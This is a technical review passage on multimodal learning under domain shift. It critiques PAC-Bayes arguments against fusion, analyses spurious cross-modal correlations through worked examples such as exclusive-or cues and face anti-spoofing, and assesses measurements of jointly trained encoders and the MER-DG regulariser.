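A PAC-Bayes bound limits how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data, according to how much it learned from the training data. It needs a prior $\Pi$, which is a distribution over classifiers chosen before training, and a posterior $\mathcal{Q}$, which is the distribution after training. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ training examples,

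$$R(\mathcal{Q}) \;\le\; \hat R(\mathcal{Q}) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\Pi) + \ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the training error and $R$ the expected error on new examples. The KL divergence is the complexity term. It is large if training moved the classifier far from the prior or fixed its weights very precisely.

Lin and colleagues work this out for a linear classifier with one weight per feature. They choose a Gaussian prior centred on zero and approximate the posterior by a Gaussian around the best-fitting weights. The complexity term then grows as

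$$O(d) + O(K) \;\text{ for one modality}, \qquad O(dM) + O(K\log M) \;\text{ for } M \text{ modalities},$$

where $O(d)$ means at most some constant times $d$. The first part counts weights. The second counts the extra directions in which fakes vary, one per attack type.

To get a feeling for the sizes, set the constants to 1 and keep only the part that counts weights. Lin and colleagues use $d = 768$ features per modality. With a round 30,000 training examples, the square root is

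$$\sqrt{\frac{768}{60{,}000}} \approx 0.11 \;\text{ for } M = 1, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2{,}304}{60{,}000}} \approx 0.20 \;\text{ for } M = 3 .$$

The error bound rises from 11 to 20 points above the training error. The real constants may be quite different, so only the ratio, $\sqrt 3$, carries over.

Class asymmetry barely affects the bound here. Ten types of attack would add 10 to the 768 and leave the result at 0.11. Loosening the bound as much as two extra modalities do would take about 1,500 attack types. If the fakes formed one tight cloud, as the live faces do, three modalities would still give 0.20.

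The growth comes from the number of features, not the number of modalities. The video encoder in Yarici and AlRegib's kitchen experiments produces 2,304 features, so video alone would get 0.20 in this calculation. A fusion module that compressed three modalities into 768 numbers would bring the classifier's term back to 0.11. Feature counts also predicted accuracy poorly in those experiments, as the comparison of audio and optical flow showed.

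The $K \log M$ term is also a problem because it is zero at $M = 1$, where the unimodal formula has $O(K)$. Lin and colleagues remark in the appendix that different noise levels make the term depend on $M$, but they state the logarithm without deriving it.

A logarithm could come from their intermediate steps, where the term is a sum of $\tfrac12\ln(1+\lambda_i)$ over the directions in which attacks vary. Here $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the fakes stand out from the noise in direction $i$, and every modality contributes to it. If the contributions are equal, $\lambda_i$ grows in proportion to $M$, and its logarithm grows like $\log M$ plus a constant, which would also fix the case of $M = 1$. But the complexity would then rise because the fakes stand out more, even though standing out should make them easier to detect.

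### From the source domains to a new one

Lin and colleagues write the PAC-Bayes bound with target-domain error on the left and source-domain error on the right. The standard theorem doesn't allow this, because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. It bounds only the error on new faces from the source datasets.

In the regression example from the background section, the two-input predictor had a mean squared error of 0.94 in the source domains and about 55 in the target. The square root in a PAC-Bayes bound shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, but no amount of source data would have reduced the target error.

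A bound for a new domain needs a term for the shift. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that the same features go with the same label probabilities in both domains. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then gives

$$R_T \;\le\; \hat R_S + \text{(square-root term)} + \sqrt{2\,D_{\text{JS}}(P_S, P_T)},$$

with natural logarithms in the JS divergence. Lin and colleagues have the ingredients for such a bound but never combine them. If they did, an extra modality would pull the terms in different directions. It can lower the training error $\hat R_S$, it raises the square-root term unless the fusion module compresses the features, and it cannot reduce the shift of the features.

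If the link between features and labels changes across domains, the bound needs a fourth term for that change, and an extra modality can make this term smaller. For example, a colour picture of a convincing mask might indicate "live" in a dataset without masks and "fake" in one with many. Adding an infrared image that reveals the mask makes the correct label the same in both.

The calculation also counts only the classifier's weights, as if the encoders did not depend on the training data. But in their experiments, Lin and colleagues train small adapters inside each encoder on the same faces, and the bound does not account for these adapters.

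Even without these gaps, a looser upper bound would not prove a larger error. A unimodal model with an upper bound of 25% might have a true error of 20%, while a fused model with an upper bound of 30% has a true error of 10%. Proving that fused models do worse would require a lower bound on their error that exceeds the unimodal error. Yang and Ma prove a lower bound, but it limits how accurately anyone can estimate the worst-case loss, and it does not depend on the number of modalities.

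### Class asymmetry and class imbalance

Class asymmetry is different from class imbalance, which is an unequal number of examples. A dataset with 1,000 live faces and 1,000 fakes of ten kinds is balanced but asymmetric. A dataset with 1,900 live faces and 100 printed photographs is imbalanced, but its fakes may be nearly as compact as its live faces. Lin and colleagues sample evenly from both classes and all source domains during training, which balances the classes but leaves the fakes scattered.

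Balanced sampling still leaves a smaller imbalance among the fakes. Lin and colleagues train on batches of 48 examples, with about 24 live faces and 24 fakes in each. With ten equally common attack types, each type supplies two or three of the fakes.

Yang, Wang and Katabi's *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* defines the task of learning from data with true class imbalance across domains, where a class can be rare in one domain and common in another. Their training method, BoDA, tracks an upper bound on statistics that describe how well features transfer from one domain-class pair to another.

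Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, object that this line of work gives no formal guarantee for an unseen domain, and offer what they describe as the first. They bound the target error by the average source error plus several penalties. One is the share of examples close to the decision boundary. Two others measure how far the target domain differs from a mixture of the source domains, one in its inputs and the other in the label probabilities for a given input. The rest cover differences among the source domains and the error of the best single classifier for source and target together.

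Class imbalance affects the error bound through the label probabilities and the margin. Suppose that when pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) are equally common, a given X-ray is twice as likely to come from a patient with pneumonia. In a hospital with four pneumonia patients for every cardiomegaly patient, Bayes' rule makes the odds 8 to 1 for pneumonia. In a hospital with the opposite ratio, the odds are 2 to 1 for cardiomegaly. The best prediction changes even though the diseases look the same in both hospitals. Training on imbalanced data also pushes the decision boundary towards the rare class, leaving examples of that class with a smaller margin.

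Cao and colleagues warn that aligning domains can be harmful when classes are imbalanced. If a method forces the features of the two hospitals to have the same overall distribution, it may match pneumonia in one with cardiomegaly in the other. The same could happen to a multimodal model that aligns its domains, but their theorem has no term for the number of modalities, and they test their method on images alone. The bound also doesn't include class proportions explicitly, so it doesn't show how much a ten-to-one imbalance, for example, would raise it. Three of its penalties involve the target distribution, which a developer cannot measure before deployment.

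### Why extra modalities help when the distribution stays fixed

Without domain shift, the best-known theory points the other way. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, compare training on a set of modalities with training on a subset of it. All examples, for training and testing, come independently from one distribution. The model first maps its inputs to a representation $g$ and then maps the representation to a prediction with $h$. The quality of a learned representation is

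$$\eta(g) = \inf_{h}\,\big[R(h\circ g) - R(h^\star\circ g^\star)\big],$$

the loss that remains above that of the true mappings $h^\star$ and $g^\star$, even with the best possible $h$. Lower is better. Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt N$,

$$R(\text{all modalities}) - R(\text{subset}) \;\le\; \eta(\hat g_{\text{all}}) - \eta(\hat g_{\text{subset}}),$$

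where $\hat g$ is the representation learned in each case. If the full set of modalities gives the better representation, it also gives the lower error once there are enough data.

Whether it gives the better representation depends on a trade-off. Huang and colleagues bound $\eta$ by the training loss, measured relative to that of the true mappings, plus complexity terms. As explained in the background section, adding modalities can lower the minimum training loss but not raise it. It also raises the complexity, as in Lin and colleagues' calculation. Modalities are therefore worth adding when the training loss falls by more than the complexity terms rise.

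In the illustrative numbers from the PAC-Bayes bound, two extra modalities would have to cut the training error by about 8 points to lower the total bound with 30,000 examples. With 3 million examples, 0.8 points would be enough. Lin and colleagues' argument about complexity considers only the penalty for added complexity, not the reduction in training error. That penalty shrinks as data accumulate, but the error added by a shift between domains does not.

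Lu (2023), in *A Theory of Multimodal Learning*, points out that Huang and colleagues' result doesn't determine how large the multimodal advantage is, and that it requires both models to use the same families of functions, although a unimodal model might do better with a different one. Lu proves a stronger separation between multimodal and unimodal learning, in a setting where the model trains on two modalities but may have only one of them at test time. The model learns to predict the second modality from the first using unlabelled pairs, and to predict the label from both using labelled examples.

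Lu's main example has inputs $x$ and $y$ and a label $z$, with

$$y = \theta x, \qquad z = \sin(1/y),$$

for an unknown $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If a learner knows these formulas and sees both inputs, a single example reveals $\theta = y/x$. If $y$ is hidden, the learner has to find $\theta$ from values of $\sin(1/(\theta x))$, which swing up and down so fast that many wrong values of $\theta$ can fit the data. A standard measure of complexity is larger for this second problem by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples.

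Lu derives two conditions for an advantage from this. There must be a learnable mapping from one modality to the other (connection), and the task must be easier with both modalities than with one (heterogeneity). Lu then proves that there are problems where the error of unimodal learning never falls below some constant, whatever family of functions it uses, while the multimodal procedure has no error. This is a true lower bound, and the case against fusion has no comparable result. However, Lu calls the example somewhat artificial, and the theory assumes that the predictor changes smoothly with its inputs.

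It also assumes that the test data come from the training distribution. Changing $\theta$ between domains shows what can happen when they don't. If $\theta$ is 0.5 in the source and 0.4 in the target, then at $x = 0.1$ a model that reconstructs $y$ from $x$ gets 0.05 instead of 0.04, and predicts a label of 0.91 when the true label is −0.13. A model that receives $y$ as input still predicts the right label. Here the second modality protects against the shift, provided the model uses it directly rather than relying on its source-domain relation to the first.

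Even without a shift, the theoretical advantage may not appear, because it also depends on how the network is trained. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves that joint training can learn fewer features from each modality than separate training does. An ensemble of separately trained models, one per modality, can then do better on new data than the jointly trained model. The ensemble still uses every modality, so in that case the jointly trained model does worse because its encoders were trained together, not because of the extra input.

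## When a correlation between modalities is spurious: definitions and worked examples

Lin and colleagues' error bound contains a term, Risk 2, that grows with any dependence between the modalities in the source domains. Some dependence is inevitable because the modalities record the same event. For example, chopping carrots involves both a moving knife and a noise, and a model can correctly associate the two. Such a correlation is spurious only if it stops predicting the label in the target domain.

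### Where the correlations come from

Two modalities can be correlated because both depend on the label. Clips of cutting show knives and contain chopping sounds, while clips of washing show sinks and contain the sound of running water, so across the dataset the video predicts the audio. This correlation generally holds in a new kitchen, because the same actions involve the same kinds of objects and sounds there.

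Picture and sound are also correlated among clips with the same label, because they record the same scene. A hard stroke of the knife produces a large movement in the picture and a loud noise in the soundtrack. This link is physical, so it holds as long as both sensors record the same event. It may not hold in a cartoon with sound effects from a studio.

Recording conditions create correlations of their own. *Additive Causal Construction for Transferable and Reconfigurable Cross-System Learning* (2026) writes the observation from sensor $m$ as

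$$T^{(m)} = g^{(m)}(X, U^{(m)}), \qquad m \in \{1, 2\},$$

where $X$ is the content and $U^{(m)}$ stands for the way the sensor records it. If noisy rooms also tend to be dark, then $U^{(1)}$ and $U^{(2)}$ are correlated, and so are picture and sound, whatever the content. A model that relies on this link is likely to become unstable when the joint distribution of $U^{(1)}$ and $U^{(2)}$ changes. The paper notes that theoretical work often assumes the problem away by treating such factors as independent across modalities.

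The quiet-kitchen example from Yarici and AlRegib mixes scene and recording conditions. The knife makes a sound in every kitchen, but the total loudness correlates with its motion only where little else makes noise.

Correlated recording noise can mislead training even without labels. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) tests linear models on synthetic data in which two modalities share a signal and also have correlated noise. An objective that predicts one modality from the other failed to recover the signal once the noise correlation reached about 0.15, while one that aligns the two representations recovered it almost perfectly up to about 0.75. The harm a correlation does therefore depends on the training objective as well as the data.

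### Reflections and flat depth

Lin and colleagues illustrate Risk 2 with a model that classifies a face as fake when the colour image shows reflections and the depth image is flat. Printed photographs and screens tend to have both features. The rule fails on a rigid mask, which may be shiny but has the relief of a face.

Whether the model fails depends on how it combines the two cues. Suppose every fake in the source domains has both cues, and each cue also occurs by accident on 10% of live faces, independently of the other, because glasses reflect light and depth sensors malfunction. A colour-only rule that rejects any face with reflections rejects 10% of live faces and accepts no fakes, for an HTER of 5%. A joint rule that rejects only faces with both cues rejects 1% of live faces and accepts no fakes, for an HTER of 0.5%, so training would favour it. In a target domain where all the fakes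 are shiny masks, the colour-only rule's HTER stays at 5%. The joint rule accepts every mask because they lack the depth cue, and its HTER rises to 50.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

These invented numbers produce a large target deficit, but they don't isolate a correlation between modalities, because depth alone also shifts. The fakes are flat in the source domain but not in the target domain. A depth-only model would do even worse than the joint rule, with an HTER of 55%. To isolate the correlation, an example needs each modality, taken alone, to look the same in both domains.

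### A cue that exists only jointly

Let the label $Y$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and give each of two modalities a bit, $B_1$ and $B_2$, that is a fair coin toss whatever the label. Their exclusive-or, $B_1 \oplus B_2$, is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose that

$$P(B_1 \oplus B_2 = Y) = 0.95 \text{ in the source}, \qquad P(B_1 \oplus B_2 = Y) = 0.5 \text{ in the target}.$$

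The bits might record which of two colour cameras and which of two depth cameras took the images, in a dataset whose makers filmed nearly all the fakes with a mismatched pair. Knowing only one of the cameras doesn't help a model tell whether the images are fake. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* calls features that a model can learn only from the interaction of modalities "paired features".

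Each modality also has a lasting cue, $C_1$ or $C_2$, which is right 75% of the time in both domains. Given the label, the two lasting cues and the joint cue make their errors independently. The best classifier for the source domain then adds up the log-odds of the cues:

$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad 2\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 2.20 .$$

The two lasting cues can't outweigh the joint cue, even when both contradict it. The best source classifier therefore always follows the joint cue, and its accuracy falls from 95% in the source to 50% in the target. A unimodal model receives one useless bit and one lasting cue, so its accuracy stays at 75%. The shift turns the fused model's 20-point lead into a 25-point deficit.

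A spurious correlation can be quite strong without reducing accuracy, provided the lasting cues together outweigh it. If the joint cue were right only 85% of the time in the source, its log-odds would be 1.73, less than those of the two lasting cues combined. The best source classifier would then follow the lasting cues when they agree and the joint cue only when they disagree. It would score 88% in the source and 75% in the target, level with the unimodal models. The joint cue matches the two lasting cues combined at 90%, where its odds are 9 to 1.

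The calculation also assumes that training finds the best source classifier, which it may not. A linear classifier on concatenated features adds up one contribution from each modality, so it cannot compute an exclusive-or and gets at most three of the four combinations of bits right. A network with a hidden layer after fusion can compute it, but only if training finds suitable weights.

Joint cues occur in real data. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched for them in VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs. They reduced each training example to the words of the question, the objects a detector found in the image, and the answer. They then used an algorithm to find combinations of words and objects that predict one answer at least 30% of the time. One such rule predicts "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image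 contains a racket. The rule is right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it matches, but it fails on a question about the sport field in the background of a picture, where the answer is soccer. The rule needs both parts, because the words alone don't identify the sport, and a question about an image with a racket could be about something else, such as the racket's colour.

About a million of the roughly 1.12 million rules combined words and objects. Many of the rules overlap, and most questions about a picture require both the question and the picture, so joint rules are to be expected. The tennis rule also did as well on the validation set (98.97%), which comes from the same distribution. The search found many joint patterns, but it doesn't show how many would break in a new domain.

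### Two tests of Risk 2

Risk 2 compares the joint distribution of the source features with the product of their marginals (the shuffled version) and does not use the label.

Without the lasting cues, the features are just the two bits. Since the labels are equally common, matching and differing pairs each make up half of the data, and all four combinations of bits have probability 1/4 in both domains. The joint distribution therefore equals the product of its marginals, so Risk 2 is zero. The joint shift on the left side of the bound, the dependence in the target and Risk 1 are also zero. The bound holds, with zero on both sides, but the error of a classifier that uses the bits rises from 5% to 50%. Only the way the label depends on the features changes between the domains.

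If two features both equal the label in every domain, a classifier that uses them never makes an error. The joint distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of two combinations, while the product of the marginals puts 1/4 on each of four, so Risk 2 is about 0.31 bits. Adding the lasting cues back to the first example raises its Risk 2 from zero to about 0.07 bits, only about a quarter of the value for the harmless pair.

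Risk 2 is therefore no guide to the damage that a spurious correlation can do, and making it small has a cost. If the features $z_1$ and $z_2$ of two modalities are independent, then

$$I(z_1; Y) + I(z_2; Y) \;\le\; I(z_1, z_2; Y) \;\le\; 1 \text{ bit}$$

for a label with two values. Two encoders that each identified every fake would need 2 bits between them, so independent features rule this out. Lin and colleagues claim that their training method drives the joint distribution towards the product of the marginals. The same method trains a separate classifier on each modality, which requires the features of every modality to predict the label and so to depend on one another. Presumably the two demands settle on some compromise, and the features never become fully independent.

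### Definitions that involve the label

Computing the same divergence within each class and averaging the results removes the correlation that comes from the label. This gives the right answer for both examples but the wrong one for a third, in which the two bits are the same but their exclusive-or matches the label 95% of the time in the target as well.

| Features | Error, source → target | Risk 2 (bits) | Risk 2 within each class (bits) |
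|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal the label everywhere | 0% → 0% | 0.31 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or is right 95%, then 50% | 5% → 50% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Exclusive-or is right 95% in both domains | 5% → 5% | 0 | 0.21 |

A cue that combines modalities can stay valid across domains. *Better Together* (2025) tracked the correlation between image and text features in the best-performing neurons of a sarcasm detector. The correlation rose to around 0.6–0.8 during training for non-sarcastic examples and was weaker for sarcastic ones. The model may have learned to recognise sarcasm by a mismatch between words and picture, which is close to what sarcasm is. Penalising all dependence between modalities within a class would discourage that cue along with the spurious ones.

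Partial information decomposition, which the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews, explains why Risk 2 gets the examples wrong. It splits the information that the modalities carry about the label into redundancy (either modality provides it), uniqueness (only one does) and synergy (only the combination does). The two copies of the label are pure redundancy, which Risk 2 detects. The two bits are pure synergy, 0.71 bits in the source, which Risk 2 does not detect at all. But the decomposition describes one distribution at a time and also gives 0.71 bits of synergy for the lasting exclusive-or, so one has to compute it in both domains to see that the synergy of the spurious one falls to zero.

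A sound definition needs both the label and a comparison of domains. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) has both. It divides the input into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$ such that

$$P_S(x^c \mid y) = P_T(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_S(x^s \mid y) \neq P_T(x^s \mid y).$$

The definition works when $x^s$ is the pair of bits, because among examples with label 1 the bits differ 95% of the time in the source and 50% in the target. It fails when $x^s$ is a single bit, because each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either label in either domain. So for several modalities, the definition has to apply to the features jointly. It is also rather broad, since a change in brightness would count as spurious even if it never helped to predict the label, though the paper claims only that a model is potentially vulnerable.

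Developers have no labels from the target domain, so in practice they can only compare source domains, as IRM does. Applied to the fused features, IRM's constraint excludes the exclusive-or only if the exclusive-or's reliability varies among the source domains, just as with the green background behind the cows.

Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, also involve the label, but they impose the constraint on one modality at a time:

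$$P(Y \mid Z_m, E = e_1) = P(Y \mid Z_m, E = e_2) \quad \text{for each modality } m,$$

where $Z_m$ is the part of the modality that the model keeps for prediction and $E$ is the environment, their term for a domain. Each bit passes, because the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given either value of the bit, in every domain. The prediction loss then gives the model a reason to keep both. Mai and Han's causal model excludes this case by assuming that the label is independent of the spurious components. Their theorem on worst-case error assumes invariance for the features of all modalities together, which the constraint on separate modalities does not ensure.

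Yarici and AlRegib condition on the label differently, by comparing source and target features within each class. For a single encoder, this comparison would miss the two bits for the same reason, but they also apply it to the fused features, where a joint pattern can appear.

### Similar failures with other causes

Many spurious cues lie inside one modality. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which collects such cues for models that read images and text, gives the example of a person walking with ski poles whom the model describes as skiing. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests audio-only models that classify recordings from one or five examples per class. Their accuracy falls when a recording shares its background noise with examples of a different class. Lin and colleagues describe a model that treats high resolution as a sign of a live face because the fakes in its training data were blurry.

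Such a cue can make a fused model worse than a unimodal one if the added modality carries it. In the regression example from the background section, the second input was misleading on its own. A target deficit is therefore not proof of a spurious cross-modal correlation, although papers sometimes treat it as one. Mai and Han present their method as a remedy for spurious cross-modal correlations, but their example is a model that misreads a negative comment because the speaker is smiling, and a video-only model could also learn to rely on a smile.

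*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) distinguishes cues within one modality from cues between modalities. Its example of the first is black clothing, which appears in 13 positive and 8 negative training videos of the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSI. Its example of the second is a clip that an existing model classifies correctly from the text alone but incorrectly when it also receives the sound and picture. The paper suggests that cross-modal correlations overrode the text. But a misleading tone of voice would have the same effect without any correlation between modalities, and one clip is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

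A fused model may also neglect one of its inputs. *UniMod* (2026) describes a system for detecting glaucoma from a photograph of the retina and a doctor's notes. If the notes often contain the words "suspected glaucoma", the model can do well without learning to interpret the photograph, and it then fails when the notes are vague or missing. The paper calls this exploiting superficial correlations between modalities, but the model in the example relies almost entirely on text and so has the same weakness as a text-only model.

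Swapping inputs can help to tell these cases apart. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, study large language models that also take in pictures and sound, and ask them questions about the sound. They take two clips, $o$ and $x$, for which the same question has different answers, and form all four combinations of image and sound. Let $m_{uv}$ be the model's preference for the answer of clip $o$, as a difference of log-probabilities, when the image comes from clip $u$ and the sound from clip $v$. The effects of the sound and the image are

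$$E_A = \tfrac12\big[(m_{oo} - m_{ox}) + (m_{xo} - m_{xx})\big], \qquad E_V = \tfrac12\big[(m_{oo} - m_{xo}) + (m_{ox} - m_{xx})\big],$$

and their interaction is

$$\psi = \tfrac12\,(m_{oo} - m_{ox} - m_{xo} + m_{xx}).$$

A model that uses only the sound has $E_V = 0$ and $\psi = 0$, while one that answers from the picture has a large $E_V$, the failure Ma and Lin set out to measure. This failure can arise because picture and sound nearly always agree in natural clips, so training rewards an answer based on either. If a model instead prefers clip $o$'s answer by an amount $L$ when picture and sound match, and the other answer by $L$ when they don't, both main effects are zero and $\psi = 2L$. Removing or replacing one input at a time could not separate this joint effect from the effect of a single modality.

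Ma and Lin's summary score measures the image's share of the two main effects. It leaves out $\psi$, so a purely joint cue would not show up in it. Their grid can also supply training data without such a cue. If each combination is labelled with the answer for its sound, each image appears equally often with both answers. The same is true of matched pairs and of mismatched pairs.

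## What joint training does to each encoder: measurements inside trained networks

A cue that exists only in the combination of two modalities can't be detected in either one alone, so finding it in a trained network requires testing the network's parts both separately and together. Yarici and AlRegib did this with their video-and-audio network for EPIC-Kitchens and conclude that joint training harms both encoders, an effect they call Fusion Overfitting. Because the loss depends only on the fused features, each encoder learns features that are useful in combination with the other encoder's under the recording conditions of the source kitchens. It also loses features that would work alone in any kitchen.

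Yarici and AlRegib write in their plain-language summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning that the video stream learns to expect a particular sound pattern. This can only happen indirectly, because a video encoder in a late-fusion network never receives the sound, but during training the gradient of the fused loss favours visual features that are useful in combination with the current audio features.

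An older explanation is modality competition, in which the network learns one modality first and leaves the others undertrained. This can happen without domain shift. The measurements show fairly clearly that joint training weakens the encoders, but they are much poorer evidence of why.

### Encoders trained alone and together

Yarici and AlRegib compared the jointly trained network's encoders with encoders of the same design trained on a single modality.

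| Measurement | Video, alone | Video, joint | Audio, alone | Audio, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in unseen kitchens | 59.46% | 56.53% | 44.17% | 42.32% |
| Similarity of source and target features (linear CKA) | 0.186 | 0.147 | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| Effective rank (RankMe) | 265.5 | 235.9 | 163.6 | 144.1 |
| Accuracy of predicting the kitchen | 81.87% | 82.69% | 65.41% | 67.14% |

All eight comparisons go the way Fusion Overfitting predicts. They differ a good deal in what they can prove.

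When tested alone, the jointly trained video encoder is 2.93 points less accurate than its separately trained counterpart, and the audio encoder is 1.85 points less accurate. Yarici and AlRegib don't report how much these figures vary across random seeds, but another laboratory found the same pattern. In *Bridging Domain Generalization to Multimodal Domain Generalization via Unified Representations*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained video, audio and optical flow encoders together. In unseen kitchens, these were 1.60, 2.08 and 0.96 points less accurate, respectively, than separately trained encoders. They repeated the comparison with two methods for improving generalisation, and the jointly trained encoder was worse in all nine cases. Their fused model still beat every unimodal model, so weaker encoders do not necessarily make a weaker fused model.

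Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of features are. If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds the features of one clip, with the mean of each feature subtracted, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two sets match up to rotation and scale, and 0 if no feature in one set correlates with any feature in the other. Yarici and AlRegib compute it between source and target clips of the same action and average over actions. Joint training lowers it by 21% for video and 29% for audio, and two related measures fall by 14% to 22%.

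Two properties of CKA limit what follows from this. First, CKA subtracts the mean, which removes any constant shift. If every clip of cutting shifted by the same vector in feature space in a new kitchen, CKA would not change, although the clips might now be on the wrong side of a decision boundary. Second, CKA requires each row of $X$ to correspond to the same row of $Y$. Clips from different kitchens have no natural pairing, and Yarici and AlRegib don't explain how they matched them. If they matched them at random, the result depends on the number of dimensions the features occupy. For two unrelated sets of $n$ clips with $d$ uncorrelated features of equal variance, linear CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 400 clips, that is 0.20 for 100 features and 0.16 for 75. A network that only used fewer dimensions would then appear less well aligned across kitchens.

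The jointly trained encoders do use fewer dimensions. RankMe, the measure of effective rank, starts from the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the feature matrix, which give the strength of its independent directions, and computes

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four equally strong directions give a value of 4. If one direction has 70% of the total strength and the other three have 10% each, the value is 2.6. In the unseen kitchens, joint training lowers the value by 11% for video and 12% for audio.

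A lower rank is not bad in itself, because a linear classifier for eight actions needs at most seven directions and both encoders have far more. The measurement also doesn't show which features disappeared. The rank could be lower because the encoder replaced features that work across kitchens with kitchen-specific ones, or because it learned less overall.

In a more specific test of domain information, Yarici and AlRegib froze each encoder and trained a classifier to predict from its features which of the three kitchens a clip came from. Joint training raised this classifier's accuracy by 0.82 points on video features and 1.73 points on audio features. These changes are small, and again no measure of spread is given. With a test set of 2,000 clips, an accuracy of 82% would have a standard error of 0.86 points. The kitchens may also differ in their mix of actions, so features that identify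 the action could help identify the kitchen. The action classifier may also not use the extra information about the kitchen.

Measuring the encoders' rank and domain information before any training on the kitchen data would help. The encoders start with weights learned from large video and sound collections, and one that changes little during joint training might keep pre-trained features that identify the room. Higher domain information could then reflect too little training on the kitchen data.

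### Dependence in the fused classifier

Some of the harm occurs outside the encoders. When Yarici and AlRegib set the trained network's audio features to zero, its accuracy in unseen kitchens fell from 59.09% to 48.15%. When they tested the video encoder from the same kind of network alone, presumably with a new classifier, it reached 56.53%. The video features were therefore good enough for 56.53% accuracy, but the fused classifier could not reach it without the audio.

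That gap of 8.4 points is larger than the 2.9 points the encoder lost through joint training. When the video features were set to zero instead, the network scored 38.47%, 3.9 points below its audio encoder alone. Part of both gaps may be due to the zeros, since the classifier was not trained on zeroed features. But the gaps suggest that studying the encoders alone can miss most of the dependence between modalities.

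### MER-DG: keeping each encoder's features diverse

Yarici and AlRegib's remedy is MER-DG (Modality-Entropy Regularization for Domain Generalization), which adds a term to the training loss for each encoder. The term is meant to keep many features active, so that the encoder retains those that work in any kitchen, even if they aren't needed for the source data.

The method treats diversity as entropy, a measure of how widely the features spread. For a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the entropy is half of $\log\det\Sigma$ plus a constant. Maximising this directly would be pointless, since the network could raise it without limit by multiplying all its features by a larger and larger number. Yarici and AlRegib therefore split it. If $\sigma_d$ now stands for the standard deviation of feature $d$ and $C$ is the correlation matrix of the $D$ features, then

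$$\log\det\Sigma = 2\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\sigma_d + \log\det C .$$

In place of the first part, they set a floor under the variation of each feature:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}} = \frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max(0,\,1-\sigma_d).$$

A feature with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds a penalty proportional to 0.7, but the penalty is zero once the standard deviation exceeds 1, so increasing it further has no benefit.

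The other part penalises features that repeat one another. For two features with correlation $\rho$, $\det C = 1-\rho^2$, whose natural logarithm is 0 if they are uncorrelated and −1.66 if $\rho = 0.9$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}} = -\frac1D\log\det(C+\epsilon I),$$

with $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ to keep the logarithm finite. The total is the original loss plus both terms for every encoder:

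$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{marg}}(Z_m)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}(Z_m)\big), \qquad \lambda = 3,$$

where $Z_m$ holds the features of modality $m$ for one batch of clips. The method adds about 1.2% to the training time.

The decorrelation term can't make all the video features uncorrelated within a batch, because a batch has only 48 clips and the video encoder has 2,304 features. The correlation matrix of 48 examples has at most 47 non-zero eigenvalues, so its determinant would always be zero without $\epsilon$. The term can only make those 47 eigenvalues more equal, which amounts to pushing the clips in a batch equally far apart, including clips of the same action.

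MER-DG raises the fused model's accuracy in unseen kitchens from 59.09% to 62.82%, while accuracy in the source kitchens falls slightly, from 77.21% to 76.88%. It barely affects models trained on one modality, with video going from 59.46% to 59.51% and audio from 44.17% to 44.01%. None of the four standard regularisers that Yarici and AlRegib tried on the fused model gained more than 1.12 points. The benefit is therefore specific to joint training, as expected under both explanations.

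Most of the improvement comes from the variance floor, which reaches 62.55% without the decorrelation term. Preserved features don't easily explain this, because a network can satisfy the floor by scaling up the features it already has, and a linear classifier can undo the scaling. But scaling also changes how strongly each modality influences the fused prediction and how fast each encoder learns, so the floor might instead work by balancing the modalities.

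On the Human-Animal-Cartoon collection, the same comparison shows a larger gain, from 63.70% to 71.43%. Some of that gain may be due to a weak baseline, since *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 66.34% from ordinary training on the same two modalities.

### Undertrained encoders without any domain shift

Wang, Tran and Feiszli described the problem of unequal learning before anyone connected it with unseen domains. They used Kinetics, a dataset of 260,000 clips of 400 human actions, with training and test clips from the same distribution. Each of four fused networks was one to four points less accurate than its best unimodal counterpart. The audio-video network had a lower training error than the video network but a higher validation error, so it had overfitted more. Training each encoder alone first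 and then fine-tuning the fused network did not help.

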